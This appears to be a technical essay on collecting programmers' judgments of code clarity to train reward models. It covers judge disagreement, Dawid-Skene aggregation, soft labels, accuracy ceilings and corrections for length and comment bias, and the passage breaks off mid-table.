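*Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner, 2020) is the largest study of professionals' judgments of maintainability. Its 70 participants were software analysts, researchers and developers from three universities and from companies such as Airbus, BMW and Facebook. They submitted 1,976 assessments of Java classes from five open-source and four commercial projects. The final dataset contains the 519 classes that received at least three valid assessments.

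The researchers grouped the classes by automatic measures such as size and nesting, then oversampled the small groups, where they expected to find unusual code, because a random sample would have consisted mostly of ordinary classes. Each participant saw one class at a time and responded to five statements about it: that it was easy to read, that its meaning was clear, that it was complex, that it should be split into smaller parts, and that it was maintainable overall.

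The four answers ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. The researchers discarded assessments completed much faster than average and treated some combinations of answers as implausible, such as calling a class maintainable but unreadable, incomprehensible and highly complex. Agreement that a class was maintainable correlated most strongly with agreement that its meaning was clear (0.80), but the correlations with the other three statements were nearly as strong (0.72 to 0.74 in absolute value).

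Schnappinger and colleagues measured dissent by comparing every two assessments of the same class, 2,872 comparisons in all. In 73.4% of them, the participants differed on at least one of the five statements. This is unsurprising, since two people with nearly the same view will often choose neighboring answers on at least one statement. The researchers called dissent significant when the differences added up to more than five points, an average of more than one point per statement. This happened in 17.2% of comparisons, and in 1.2% the total exceeded ten points out of a possible 15. Two participants gave almost opposite answers about one class. It mixed simple and complex methods, and it had good documentation but variable names that explained little, so both participants could support their answers with examples from the code.

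Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill (2024), in *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, describe the 17% as a share of source files, but it is a share of comparisons between assessments. A class with four assessments contributes six comparisons, so the proportion of classes with at least one serious disagreement could be considerably higher. The 17% is also not corrected for chance, so it can't be compared with Sergeyuk and colleagues' alpha.

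Borg and colleagues also cite a human baseline for this dataset. An average expert's judgments of whether each class is maintainable have an F1 score of 0.88 against the consensus. F1 combines precision, the share of classes called maintainable that really are, with recall, the share of maintainable classes that were found. But 78% of the classes are maintainable by consensus, so a program that called every class maintainable would also score 0.88. The experts did better than that program at ranking classes. Their ratings put a randomly chosen maintainable class and a randomly chosen unmaintainable one in the right order about 83% of the time.

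### Carelessness, context and taste

Two judges can disagree because one of them misread the code. They can also read it correctly but imagine different circumstances. One judge of the terse invoice function may assume that everyone on the team knows the record layout, while another pictures a newcomer. Or they may differ only in taste, as when one finds a loop clearer and the other a single expression. A collector should remove the careless answers, supply the missing context and keep the differences of taste, so it helps to find out which kind of disagreement is most common.

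The best evidence on why judges disagree comes from general chat answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets with several judgments per pair and found opposing preferences in 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second. They then read samples of these disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often several for one pair. Differing preferences for length or detail were a likely cause in 38% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 44% from the second, and unclear requests in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which some judges may have missed or considered minor, were a likely cause in 14% and 24%. They concluded that most disagreement reflected individual preferences rather than mistakes by the judges. However, they were inferring the judges' motives from the text, and they agreed only moderately with one another about the causes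 (a kappa of just under 0.6).

Showing judges the same pair twice, some time apart, measures carelessness more directly. Suppose judges repeat their own answer 90% of the time, while two different judges agree on 70% of pairs. Assume that each judge has a fixed opinion about each pair but clicks the opposite answer by mistake with probability $e$. A judge gives the same answer twice by making no mistake or by making one both times, so $(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.9$, and $e$ is about 5%. If two judges' opinions match on a share $T$ of pairs, their answers match with probability $0.9T + 0.1(1-T) = 0.7$, which gives $T = 0.75$. Perfectly careful judges would therefore still disagree on 25% of pairs, down from 30%.

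Buse and Weimer's study had no repeated snippets, as Shape of Code points out, so nobody can do this calculation for the best-known readability dataset. Vitale and colleagues found self-contradictory ratings in it, but these are only indirect evidence. Even with repeats, a judge who remembers the first answer will seem more consistent than they are, and one who misreads the code the same way twice will seem careful. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the assumption that people always have a stable preference to report. A programmer who sees no real difference between two versions may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which is another reason to offer a tie.

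Written reasons are the best way to find out when judges have different contexts in mind. If one judge writes "fine, since the fields are documented" and another writes "I can't tell what the fields are", they are judging different situations. The collector can confirm this by showing the same pair of code samples to new judges and giving only half of them the field list. If the judges with the list agree with each other more than those without it, the original instructions left out something that mattered.

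Differences in taste show up as patterns across items. Suppose four judges each see ten pairs that contrast a loop with an expression. Two always choose the loop and two always choose the expression. Every pair splits two to two, which looks like random clicking when each pair is examined separately. But a judge clicking at random would have only a 1 in 512 chance of choosing the same kind of code all ten times. To use this test, the collector has to record which judge gave each answer and show each judge several pairs with the same contrast.

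Shared habits at work seem to reduce disagreement. Schnappinger et al. found significant dissent in 9.9% of comparisons between colleagues at one company, compared with 17.2% overall. They could not tell whether the cause was personal preference or familiarity with a field, such as insurance or cars. Colleagues also know the same conventions and may have written or reviewed the same code.

### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene procedure

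The simplest way to combine conflicting answers is to take the majority's answer as the consensus label. This works reasonably well when all judges are about equally reliable. If some are much better than others, two careless judges can outvote a careful one.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method for medical records, where several doctors may describe the same patient differently and nobody knows the right answers. It estimates the right answers and each doctor's reliability together, using each to improve the other. The example below applies it to 20 pairs of functions judged by A, B and C. Because the functions in each pair are assigned to sides at random, one accuracy per judge is enough.

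| Votes | Number of pairs | Chance that the majority is right, first pass | Chance that the majority is right, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 13 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 3 | 95% | 97% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 3 | 95% | 97% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 1 | 63% | 34% |

1. Take the majority's answer as provisionally right for every pair.
2. Score the judges against these answers. A is right on 19 of 20 pairs, or 95%. B and C are right on 17 each, or 85%.
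3. Use the accuracies to work out how likely each answer is. For the pair in the last row, either B and C are right and A is wrong, with a likelihood of $0.85 \times 0.85 \times 0.05 = 0.036$, or the reverse is true, with a likelihood of $0.95 \times 0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.021$. The majority is therefore right with a probability of $0.036/(0.036+0.021)$, or 63%.
4. Score the judges again, using the probabilities as partial credit. The disputed pair now counts as 0.63 of a correct answer for B and C and 0.37 for A. A's accuracy rises to 95.3%, and that of B and C falls to 83.0%.
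5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

On the fourth pass, the majority's chance of being right on the disputed pair falls below half, and it eventually settles at 34%. A's accuracy ends at 97% and B's and C's at 82% each, so A's vote outweighs the other two combined. With only 20 pairs, a single different vote could reverse this result.

The full procedure estimates how often each judge gives each answer for each possible true answer. This makes it useful for ratings, where judges may be strict or lenient. Passonneau and Carpenter show that a judge who gives the same mix of answers whatever the truth has no influence on the result. A consistently strict judge remains useful because the procedure corrects for the strictness. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, speed up the calculation by choosing the most likely answer after each pass instead of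 carrying the probabilities forward. In their tests, this was up to about eight times faster and similarly accurate.

Schnappinger and colleagues used the procedure to turn their assessments into consensus labels, with starting weights that depended on how plausible and how hurried each assessment was. But the procedure assumes that every item has one true answer and that judges make their mistakes independently. The first assumption holds for a patient's medical history, which exists whether or not doctors record it correctly, but it much less obviously holds for the maintainability of a class when qualified people read it with different needs.

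Dawid-Skene can give badly wrong results when judges differ in taste. Suppose six of ten judges always find loops clearer and four always find expressions clearer. On a set of such pairs, the procedure soon estimates that the six are always right and the four always wrong, which turns a 60-to-40 split of opinion into near certainty that loops are clearer. It would also treat a minority judge's vote on any other pair as evidence for the opposite answer. Dawid-Skene is therefore safest for questions with a right answer, such as what a function returns. The collector can use it on comprehension checks to find unreliable judges, and then give all reliable judges equal weight on clarity.

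### Discarding disputed pairs or keeping the vote shares

Many collectors drop items on which judges disagree, as Liu and colleagues did with more than half of their preference pairs. This inflates agreement figures calculated afterwards. When Shape of Code kept only the 62% of snippets on which students' ratings varied least, alpha among third- and fourth-year students rose from about 0.33 to 0.45, though the students were no more reliable than before. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) criticizes an earlier study of text labels for the same practice and recommends calculating agreement on the complete data.

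Keeping only pairs on which all $k$ judges agree distorts a reward model by multiplying every score difference by $k$, because it raises the odds that the more popular version wins to the $k$th power. In the invoice pair, for example, 73% of programmers prefer the spelled-out version, so the correct score difference under the Bradley-Terry model is 1. If three judges compare each of many such pairs, all three choose the more popular version with probability $0.73^3 = 0.389$ and the other with probability $0.27^3 = 0.020$. The more popular version therefore wins 95% of the unanimous pairs, which corresponds to a score difference of 3.

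| Treatment of three judges' votes | Pairs kept | Share won by the more popular version | Score difference learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vote shares | 100% | 73% | 1.0 |
| Use the majority's answer | 100% | 82% | 1.5 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 41% | 95% | 3.0 |

The order of the two versions is right in every row, so a test of ranking accuracy would not reveal the problem. But during training, the clarity score is weighed against other rewards and the penalty for drifting from the original model, so tripling the differences gives clarity three times the intended weight. Filtering also changes what the data covers. Mokhova and colleagues' judges differed most over comments, so a filter would probably remove many of the pairs that could teach a reward model how divided programmers are about comments.

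Keeping the vote shares, or soft labels, avoids both problems. If a share $q$ of the judges chose version $a$ over version $b$, the loss is

$$-q \log \sigma(r_a - r_b) - (1-q)\log \sigma(r_b - r_a),$$

which is lowest when the model predicts that $a$ wins with probability $q$. Entering every vote as a separate training example has the same effect, except that pairs with more judges count for more. Training pairs with one judge each need no special treatment, since the model meets both opinions across many similar pairs.

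A reward model trained on soft labels may still fail to identify divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels with models trained on all individual votes. In one dataset, using all votes lowered the average predicted probability for the preferred answer from 79% to 67% on pairs where judges agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most judges had called a tie. The model trained on all votes therefore separated ties from clear preferences by only nine points, and it favored one side of disputed pairs about as strongly as it did when judges agreed.

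Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also works with models that predict both an average and a spread. Unlike an ordinary reward model, such a model could in principle distinguish a pair of code samples that everyone finds equally clear from a pair that divides programmers into two camps.

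### Scores fitted to individual judges

If taste causes much of the disagreement, the collector can include it in the formula. A simple version for loops and expressions sets the probability that judge $j$ chooses $a$ over $b$ at

$$\sigma\big(r_a - r_b + w_j (f_a - f_b)\big),$$

where $f$ is 1 for code with a loop and 0 for code without one, and $w_j$ is judge $j$'s personal liking for loops, set so that it averages zero over all judges. Suppose two versions have equal scores $r$. A judge with $w_j = 2$ chooses the loop 88% of the time, and one with $w_j = -2$ chooses it 12% of the time. Without the extra term, a collection in which loop lovers happened to do most of the work would overrate loops. With it, the shared score $r$ stays closer to the average programmer's view. Each judge must compare enough loops with expressions for the collector to estimate $w_j$, and the collector has to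 think of the relevant features in advance.

Vitale and colleagues showed GPT-4o three snippets that a developer had labeled readable, neutral or unreadable, and asked it to label others as that developer would. It did slightly worse than an older readability model trained on other people's ratings. On the methods in Scalabrino and colleagues' dataset, GPT-4o's average F1 score over the three labels was 0.38 however the examples were chosen, against 0.39 for the older model. On Buse and Weimer's snippets, it was 0.34 to 0.35, against 0.37.

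This is weak evidence against personalized models. Three examples provide little information about anyone's taste, especially if up to a third of the ratings contradict each other. GPT-4o also had no access to the other developers' ratings, which the older model had learned from, and it is much weaker than current models. A fairer test would start with a general reward model and adjust it to each judge using several dozen of their choices, including repeats.

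Whether personal scores are useful depends on who will read the code. A company could train a reward model on its own developers' choices. Schnappinger et al.'s data suggest those choices would be easier to predict, because colleagues disagreed less. A model that writes code for everyone has to produce one version without knowing who will read it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diverse opinions lose that diversity if they end up selecting a single target. For code, a modest compromise is to give nearly equal scores to two versions that programmers disagree about, so that training doesn't push the model toward either.

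### The accuracy ceiling

When judges disagree, no reward model can match all of them. Vitale and colleagues considered an ideal general model that gives each snippet its most common label. It would match an individual developer's label only 64% of the time on the methods in Scalabrino and colleagues' dataset and 47% of the time on Buse and Weimer's snippets.

For pairwise choices, the agreement between judges is enough to estimate this accuracy ceiling. Suppose that on every pair, each judge independently picks the more popular version with probability $p$. Two judges agree if both pick it or both pick the other, so they agree on a share $A = p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of pairs. The best possible model always predicts the more popular version and matches a single judge with probability $p$. Solving for $p$ gives

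$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}.$$

If two judges agree on 70% of pairs, the ceiling is $(1 + \sqrt{0.4})/2$, or about 82%. The same calculation appears in the Dawid-Skene example, where B and C agreed on 14 of the 20 pairs (70%) and each had an estimated accuracy of 82%.

The formula assumes two answers with no ties, judges drawn independently from the same population, and a model that isn't told which judge it is predicting. It also assumes that all pairs are equally disputed, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that judges are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the other 60%. They still agree on $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ of pairs, but now the best model is right on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, which is also 70%. These two cases are the extremes, so for any mixture of easy and disputed pairs, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the value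 from the formula.

| Agreement between two judges | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

A reward model that matches individual judges 75% of the time could therefore be at its limit or have room to improve, even if the collector knows that judges agree on 70% of pairs. Having several judges per pair can narrow the range of possible limits. With ten judges, the collector can predict each one's choice from the majority of the other nine and count how often the prediction is right. The collector has to leave out the judge's own vote because it would otherwise help determine the prediction.

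The maximum possible accuracy is higher on majority labels because some of the individual variation cancels out. If every pair has $p = 0.82$, the best model matches the majority of three judges 91% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the report also states how many judges labeled each test pair and whether anyone removed disputed pairs.

Knowing the judge also lets a model match more answers, to the extent that disagreement comes from stable taste. In the earlier example, judges repeated their own answers 90% of the time, which implied that about 5% of answers were slips. A model that knew each judge's opinions perfectly could match 95% of their answers, while a general model could match at most 82%. The most that personalized scores could gain is the difference, which is at least 13 points here. The collector can measure this difference with a few dozen repeated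 pairs before deciding whether to build personalized scores.

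## How length and comments sway judgments

If most programmers pick the commented version out of habit, their judgments will agree even though the choice has little to do with clarity. The high agreement makes the ceiling on the reward model's accuracy look high, but the model learns the habit. Hiring more judges doesn't help, since they share the same habit.

But a judge can also have good reasons to prefer longer or commented code. Here is the middle of the spelled-out invoice function with two comments added:

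```python
    # Go through the invoices.
    for date, quantity, unit_price, is_unpaid in invoices:
        # An invoice dated on the cutoff belongs to the previous period.
        if is_unpaid and date > cutoff_date:
            total += quantity * unit_price
```

The upper comment repeats the line below it. The lower one explains why the code uses `>` and not `>=`. Nobody could learn the reason from the code itself, and without the comment a maintainer might "fix" the operator. The lower comment is a good reason to prefer this version, but a judge who prefers it just because it has comments gives the same answer in the data. Length causes the same problem, because a function can be longer due to descriptive names, which make it clearer, or a needless variable, which doesn't.

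The evidence that length and comments change programmers' judgments of clarity is much stronger than the evidence that they make those judgments worse.

### What predicted ratings in the early readability models

Comments were a surprisingly weak predictor of ratings in the first readability model. Buse and Weimer tested how well each feature of a snippet predicted its ratings on its own. The strongest predictor was the number of identifiers (names of variables, methods and so on) per line, and snippets with more of them tended to get lower ratings. The number of characters per line had 96% of that feature's predictive power, while the number of comments had only 33%, less than blank lines.

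Their explanation is that programmers tend to comment code that was already hard to read, so the help from the comments and the difficulty of the code roughly cancel out. Later data support this. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, analyzed 604,000 methods from large open-source projects in five languages. In Python, methods without comments averaged 12 lines, methods with one comment 18, and methods with several comments 34, not counting the comments themselves. Commented methods were also more complex. Nobody rated these methods for clarity, but the pattern is strong enough to mislead anyone who compares commented and uncommented code from real projects. The 33% therefore doesn't show that comments hardly affect judges. Testing that requires adding comments to a piece of code, or removing them, without changing anything else.

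Length didn't appear in Buse and Weimer's model, because they defined every feature as an average or maximum per line. Posnett and colleagues later reanalyzed the same ratings and found that snippet size explained most of the variation. Their own model used the number of lines, the disorder of the tokens, and Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of operators and operands. According to Chin and Holmes, ratings in this analysis rose with the number of lines and fell with volume. The two results are compatible, since the same tokens are probably easier to read when spread over more lines. In the invoice example, the spelled-out version has 50% more lines than the compact one but only 12% more characters, excluding indentation. Whether judges seem to prefer longer code can therefore depend on whether the collector counts lines or characters.

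### Adding comments to the same code

The most useful experiment on comments tested bad ones as well as good ones. In *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, Börstler and Paech (2016) took five Java methods of 22 to 54 lines from open-source projects and prepared each with informative comments, with comments that only repeated the code, and with no comments. Above one loop, for example, the informative comment was "Add all available analysis data (sublines)" and the repeating one was "Add sublines". Börstler and Paech also varied whether the code used method chains, which join several calls in a single expression, or separate statements.

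The 104 students read each method and rated its readability from 1 to 5. They then saw it again with gaps and had to fill in the missing code. The results below average the published ratings over all five methods.

| Version | Mean readability rating | Accuracy in filling the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Informative comments | 2.95 | 43–45% |
| Repeating comments | 2.67 | 43–45% |
| No comments | 2.52 | 43–45% |

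Comments that only repeated the code still raised ratings by about a third as much as informative comments did. On two of the five methods, the version with repeating comments was rated highest of the three. Börstler and Paech suspect that the students were biased toward the mere presence of comments, and these two methods are the best evidence for that. On another method, though, the version with repeating comments was rated lowest, so the bias can't have been very strong or very uniform.

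The equal accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the gaps replaced method chains, and a comment about a loop's purpose doesn't help much in restoring a particular chain of calls. Every version also kept the comment above the method describing its general purpose, which left less for the other comments to explain. A comment could have helped a student understand why the code was there without raising this score.

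Later experiments didn't reproduce the pattern. *Replication of a Study about the Impact of Method Chaining and Comments* (Sampaio and Sampaio, 2024) found nearly the reverse. As Chin and Holmes summarize it, comments improved comprehension but not ratings. Chin and Holmes also describe a partial replication by Nielebock and colleagues, in which participants called comments helpful although comments changed neither ratings nor comprehension. None of the three experiments found that comments raised both ratings and comprehension.

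### Comments that felt helpful

In *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 20 computer science students as they worked out what 12 short Java programs would print. Each student saw a program either with or without comments, so ten students worked on each version. Afterwards they rated how difficult each program was and how much its comments had contributed. The arrows in the table point from the version without comments to the version with them.

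| Program | Correct answers | Felt difficulty (1 = easy, 5 = difficult) | Rated contribution of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a peak in an array | 70% → 30% | 2.7 → 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Find the longest common subsequence | 50% → 70% | 3.9 → 4.2 | 3.4 |
| List prime numbers | 60% → 100% | 3.1 → 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Count palindromic substrings | 10% → 10% | 3.4 → 3.4 | 3.4 |

Comments made the prime program easier by every measure, and the average time fell from 339 to 189 seconds. Students who had comments found the peak program slightly easier, but they took 81 seconds longer and were wrong more often. They found the subsequence program harder but did better on it. When the researchers gave correctness and speed equal weight, comments helped on five programs, hurt on four and made no clear difference on three. One of the four programs where comments hurt still received a contribution rating of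 3.7, among the highest.

The students did read the comments, which took up about 23% of their eye fixations when present. But the result for any one program is uncertain, because with ten students per version, a drop from seven correct answers to three would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The researchers had also obscured informative names, so the comments had more to explain than they would in well-named code. Still, the study gives reason to doubt judges' own reports of whether a comment helped.

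### CodeFavor's experiments with comments

There is evidence that comments make language models less accurate judges of code, though it concerns correctness, speed and security rather than clarity. Liu and colleagues trained preference models called CodeFavor, which choose between two pieces of code. They normally removed comments from the test pairs and from the model-written part of the training data, because they feared that generated comments could make faulty code seem correct. To check this choice, they trained and tested Mistral Nemo and the smaller Mistral 7B with and without comments.

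| Comments in training | Comments in the test | Nemo, correctness | Nemo, overall | 7B, correctness | 7B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 63.0% | 75.7% | 59.5% | 73.5% |
| No | Yes | 59.1% | 74.8% | 53.3% | 70.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 52.1% | 70.4% | 60.5% | 69.1% |
| Yes | No | 55.8% | 69.1% | 63.2% | 67.9% |

Showing comments to models trained without them cut their accuracy on correctness by a relative 6% and 10% (about 4 and 6 percentage points) and barely affected their accuracy on speed and security. Training with comments lowered overall accuracy, the average for all three criteria, by 6% to 7% when the test pairs had comments too, and by 8% to 9% when they did not.

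Liu and colleagues suggest that models may favor faulty code with good-looking comments. That fits Nemo, whose largest loss when trained with comments was on correctness, but not the 7B model, which gained slightly on correctness and lost 13 points on security. The test pairs may also have contributed, because in each correctness pair a language model wrote the wrong version and a person wrote the right one. If the language model's code had more comments, as seems likely, a preference for comments would have lowered accuracy on these pairs. The same preference might have raised accuracy if people had written the wrong versions and the language model the right ones.

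Both models are small and date from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. Even so, the mismatch between training and test shows why a reward model trained on code without comments should not be used to score code with comments, because nothing in its training determined how it would react to them.

### Why longer code does not always win

Judges don't always favor longer code, so a collector can't correct for length by subtracting a fixed amount. In Börstler and Paech's experiment, students rated the version with method chains as more readable for two of the five methods and the version with separate statements for one, with hardly any difference for the other two. None of these differences was statistically significant. When judges disagreed about pairs of chat answers in Zhang and colleagues' study, discussed earlier, it was often because some wanted more detail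 and others less.

The setting affects judgments of clarity because it determines how much the reader already knows. A programmer offered a suggestion in their own file knows what the variables hold, so they may want only a short expression. Someone reading the same expression in a stranger's function needs the names and steps spelled out.

The effect of length also depends on which versions are compared. The spelled-out invoice function will probably beat the shorter, terse version because of its names. It will probably also beat a longer, 20-line version that checks for conditions that can never occur. If a collection has equal numbers of both kinds of pair, and the longer version wins 65% of the first kind and 35% of the second, it wins 50% overall. A check on the total would show no effect of length, although length would predict the choice quite well within each half. Collectors should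 therefore measure the effect of length separately for each kind of request and each source of code, and should not borrow a figure from someone else's dataset.

### Removing comments, matching pairs and balancing length

Removing all comments before judges see the code is easy and keeps comments from swaying their judgments at all. It also removes the topic on which Mokhova and colleagues' judges disagreed most. However, the reward model then can't be trained to distinguish useful comments from useless ones. If the collector also removes comments before scoring, as consistency requires, the code-writing model isn't rewarded for explaining why the invoice function uses `>`. Code that relied on its comments will also seem less clear to judges than it was.

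Many Python functions begin with a docstring, which documents the function but is technically a string, so a program that deletes comments may leave it in place. The collector therefore has to decide whether docstrings count as comments. Chin and Holmes found that counting them raises the share of Python methods with comments from 29% to 54%.

Matched pairs make it possible to measure the effect of comments without removing them from the data. Börstler and Paech's three versions are a good model, because the version with comments that repeat the code shows how much judges favor code just for having comments. Suppose judges prefer repeating comments to none 60% of the time, and informative comments to none 75% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, these preferences are score differences of $\log(60/40) = 0.41$ and $\log(75/25) = 1.10$. About 0.41 of the 1.10 would then be due to the presence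 of a comment and 0.69 to its content. This split is approximate, since even a repeating comment may help a little by marking where a new step begins. Someone who understands the code has to write the informative comments, so a few hundred sets are more realistic than thousands.

Balancing length means showing judges two versions of about the same length. If the collector samples eight answers to every request, there are 28 possible pairs, and the two answers in at least one pair will usually be close in length. This costs almost nothing, because the collector selects the pair before paying anyone to judge. Liu and colleagues did the opposite for their preference pairs, picking the two answers whose text differed most.

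The drawback of balancing pairs by length is that judges would never compare the terse and spelled-out invoice functions, so they would have fewer chances to reward descriptive names. The reward model will also be unreliable when it compares a short answer with a long one, because it was trained on pairs of similar length. A sensible compromise is to balance most of the pairs and leave a random sample unbalanced.

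### Asking about code and comments separately

A collector who wants to know about both the code and its comments can ask two questions. Judges first see the two versions without comments and say which is easier to understand. On a second screen, or with other judges, the comments appear, and the question concerns only them:

> Does any comment include information you could not have worked out from the code? Does any comment describe something the code does not do?

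These questions are factual because Abdelsalam and colleagues' results give little reason to trust ratings of helpfulness. The second one catches outdated comments. Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues cite evidence in *Improving Code Readability Models with Textual Features* that developers often fail to update comments when they change code, and that functions with such mismatches tend to have more defects. A judge who only notices that a version has comments may reward ones that would mislead a maintainer.

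The answers can train two separate scores, which the developer can weight later. However, the extra questions make judging take longer. If a comparison takes two minutes and the extra questions add half a minute, 10,000 judgments at $80 an hour cost about $33,300 instead of $26,700. Judges who see the code without comments may also find it harder than a maintainer would, so this design suits projects whose code should be clear without comments.

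### Adding length and comments to the Bradley-Terry model

The remaining remedy leaves the pairs alone and corrects the scores. The collector adds terms for length and comments to the formula for a judge's choice:

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \sigma\big(r_a - r_b + \beta(\log L_a - \log L_b) + \gamma(c_a - c_b)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the clarity score, $L$ is the length of the code, and $c$ is 1 if the code has comments and 0 if it has none. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly judges favor longer code and commented code when clarity is equal. Because of the logarithm, doubling the length has the same effect whether the code grows from 10 lines to 20 or from 50 to 100.

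Suppose $\beta$ is 0.8, neither version has comments, and both are equally clear. If $a$ is twice as long as $b$, the expression in brackets is $0.8 \times \log 2 = 0.55$, and $\sigma(0.55)$ is 64%.

| Length of $a$ compared with $b$ | Chance that judges choose $a$ if both are equally clear |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 54% |
| 1.5 times | 58% |
| 2 times | 64% |
| 4 times | 75% |

If the longer version also has a repeating comment, with $\gamma = 0.41$ from the matched pairs above, the total is 0.96 and judges choose that version 72% of the time. In the earlier example, they chose the spelled-out invoice function 73% of the time because it was clearer, so an ordinary reward model would give the two preferences nearly the same score difference. With the added terms, the padded version gets no credit, because the developer uses only $r$ to score new code.

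Fitting the whole formula at once does not reliably separate the effect of length from the score $r$. The network that produces $r$ reads the code and can infer its length, so it can build programmers' preference for length into $r$ while $\beta$ stays at zero, and the predictions will be just as good. The collector should estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$ first, preferably from matched pairs, and hold them fixed while the network trains. The network then has to account only for the part of the judgments that length and comments don't explain.

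### When the correction removes real clarity

The correction most easily goes wrong in its estimate of $\beta$. Not counting indentation, the spelled-out invoice function has 181 characters and the terse one 67, so it is 2.7 times as long. With $\beta = 0.8$, the correction attributes $0.8 \times \log 2.7 = 0.79$ of the original score difference of 1 to length. With the remaining difference of 0.21, the model predicts that 55% of judges would prefer the spelled-out version if length had no effect.

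Correcting for length gives the right answer if judges chose the longer version for its length. But that version is longer mostly because it uses the names `quantity` and `is_unpaid` where the terse version uses `x[1]` and `x[3]`, and those names make it easier to understand. The correction therefore discounts most of the clarity that the judges saw.

This will happen whenever the collector estimates $\beta$ from ordinary pairs in which clearer code also tends to be longer. The coefficient then captures the effects of everything that goes along with length, such as good names. A reward model corrected this way would favor short names and skipped steps, and training would push the code-writing model toward them as strongly as an uncorrected reward model would push it toward padding.

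A safer way to estimate $\beta$ is to use pairs in which the extra length adds nothing. The collector can pad a function, for example by copying a value into a second variable or by writing `if is_unpaid == True`. If judges prefer the padded version more than half of the time, the preference can hardly be about clarity. Padding probably makes code a little less clear, which offsets some of the appeal of length, so this estimate will tend to be too low. An underestimate is better than an overestimate because it leaves some bias in the scores but doesn't penalize good names.

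A single $\gamma$ for comments has the same problem, because it treats the comment explaining the cutoff the same as the one about going through the invoices. Setting $\gamma$ to the value for comments that only restate the code corrects only for the presence of a comment, so informative comments keep their advantage.

### Auditing a finished dataset

Anyone who receives a dataset of clarity judgments can check it for the effects of length and comments in an afternoon. The auditor should first compute how often the longer version won, measured in lines and in characters, and how often the commented version beat an uncommented one. With 10,000 pairs, each share has a margin of error of about one percentage point, or somewhat more if only some of the pairs differ in comments. The auditor should break these shares down by type of request and by judge, since a few people who always pick the longer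 version can produce a modest tilt in the total. It also helps to compare quick and slow judgments. If the longer version wins 75% of the quickest judgments and 55% of the slowest, some judges were probably skimming.

Dropping $r$ from the formula above leaves a model that uses only length and comments, which is then tested on judgments it was not fitted to. If two judges agree on 70% of pairs, the accuracy ceiling is between 70% and 82%. If this model reaches 52%, surface features matter little. If it reaches 66%, a reward model could come close to the lower end of the ceiling without learning anything about names, structure or logic.

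Even 66% doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because the longer and commented versions may have been better. To find out, the auditor can draw 400 pairs in which only one version has comments and show them to two groups of new judges, one seeing the original pairs and the other seeing them with the comments removed. Suppose the version that originally had comments wins 62% of the time in the first group and 54% in the second. Comments account for about 8 percentage points, with a standard error of up to 3.5, and the code accounts for the remaining 4 points above an even split. At two minutes per judgment and $80 an hour, these 800 judgments cost about $2,100.

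The last step is to find out which comments account for the 8 points. Scalabrino and colleagues proposed a measure that can help separate informative comments from those that repeat the code. It divides the number of words that a comment shares with the code's identifiers by the number of different words in the two together. They expected more overlap to mean more readable code, but a high value can also mean that the comment repeats the code. For Börstler and Paech's loop, "Add sublines" scores 0.17 and the informative comment 0.10. The measure is crude, so a programmer should read a sample of the comments to check the sorting. If the repeating comments raised a version's chances as much as the informative ones did, the judges were rewarding the mere presence of a comment, and the dataset needs the correction for $\gamma$. If only the informative ones did, the reward model should learn the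 preference for comments.

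## Whether reading judgments match the difficulty of changing code

Judgments of code clarity can pass every check for length and comments and still record only what readers think of the code. A company that trains a model on these judgments usually also wants code that its programmers can change quickly without breaking it. If readers call one of two equivalent functions clearer, does that function also take less time to change, lead to fewer errors and feel easier to the person changing it?

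The three outcomes can conflict. Suppose ten programmers add the log entry to the spelled-out invoice function and ten others add it to the compact one. The first group will probably finish sooner, but some of them might find the task easy and still put the new line outside the `if` block, so that the function logs paid invoices too.

Feitelson describes an experiment in which people took a little longer to understand loops that counted down, but made more errors on loops that started or ended in an unusual place. One interpretation is that time reflects how difficult the code is, while errors reflect how far it departs from what people expect. A study that records only time or only errors can therefore miss part of the effect.

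### Experts' reading against students' performance

Arvan and colleagues gave 44 computer science undergraduates the eight Java methods that their Delphi panel had ranked. Each student saw the methods in a different random order. The students read each method, summarized it, predicted its output for a given input and answered a question about its syntax, such as whether a certain constant appeared in a condition. They also rated how hard the method and the task were. This produced 14 measures: nine time measurements, three accuracy scores and two difficulty ratings.

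For each measure, the researchers ranked the methods by the students' average and compared that ranking with the panel's using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so if there are no ties, each correlation corresponds to a specific number of pairs in the same order.

| Students' measure | Correlation with the panel's ranking | Pairs in the same order |
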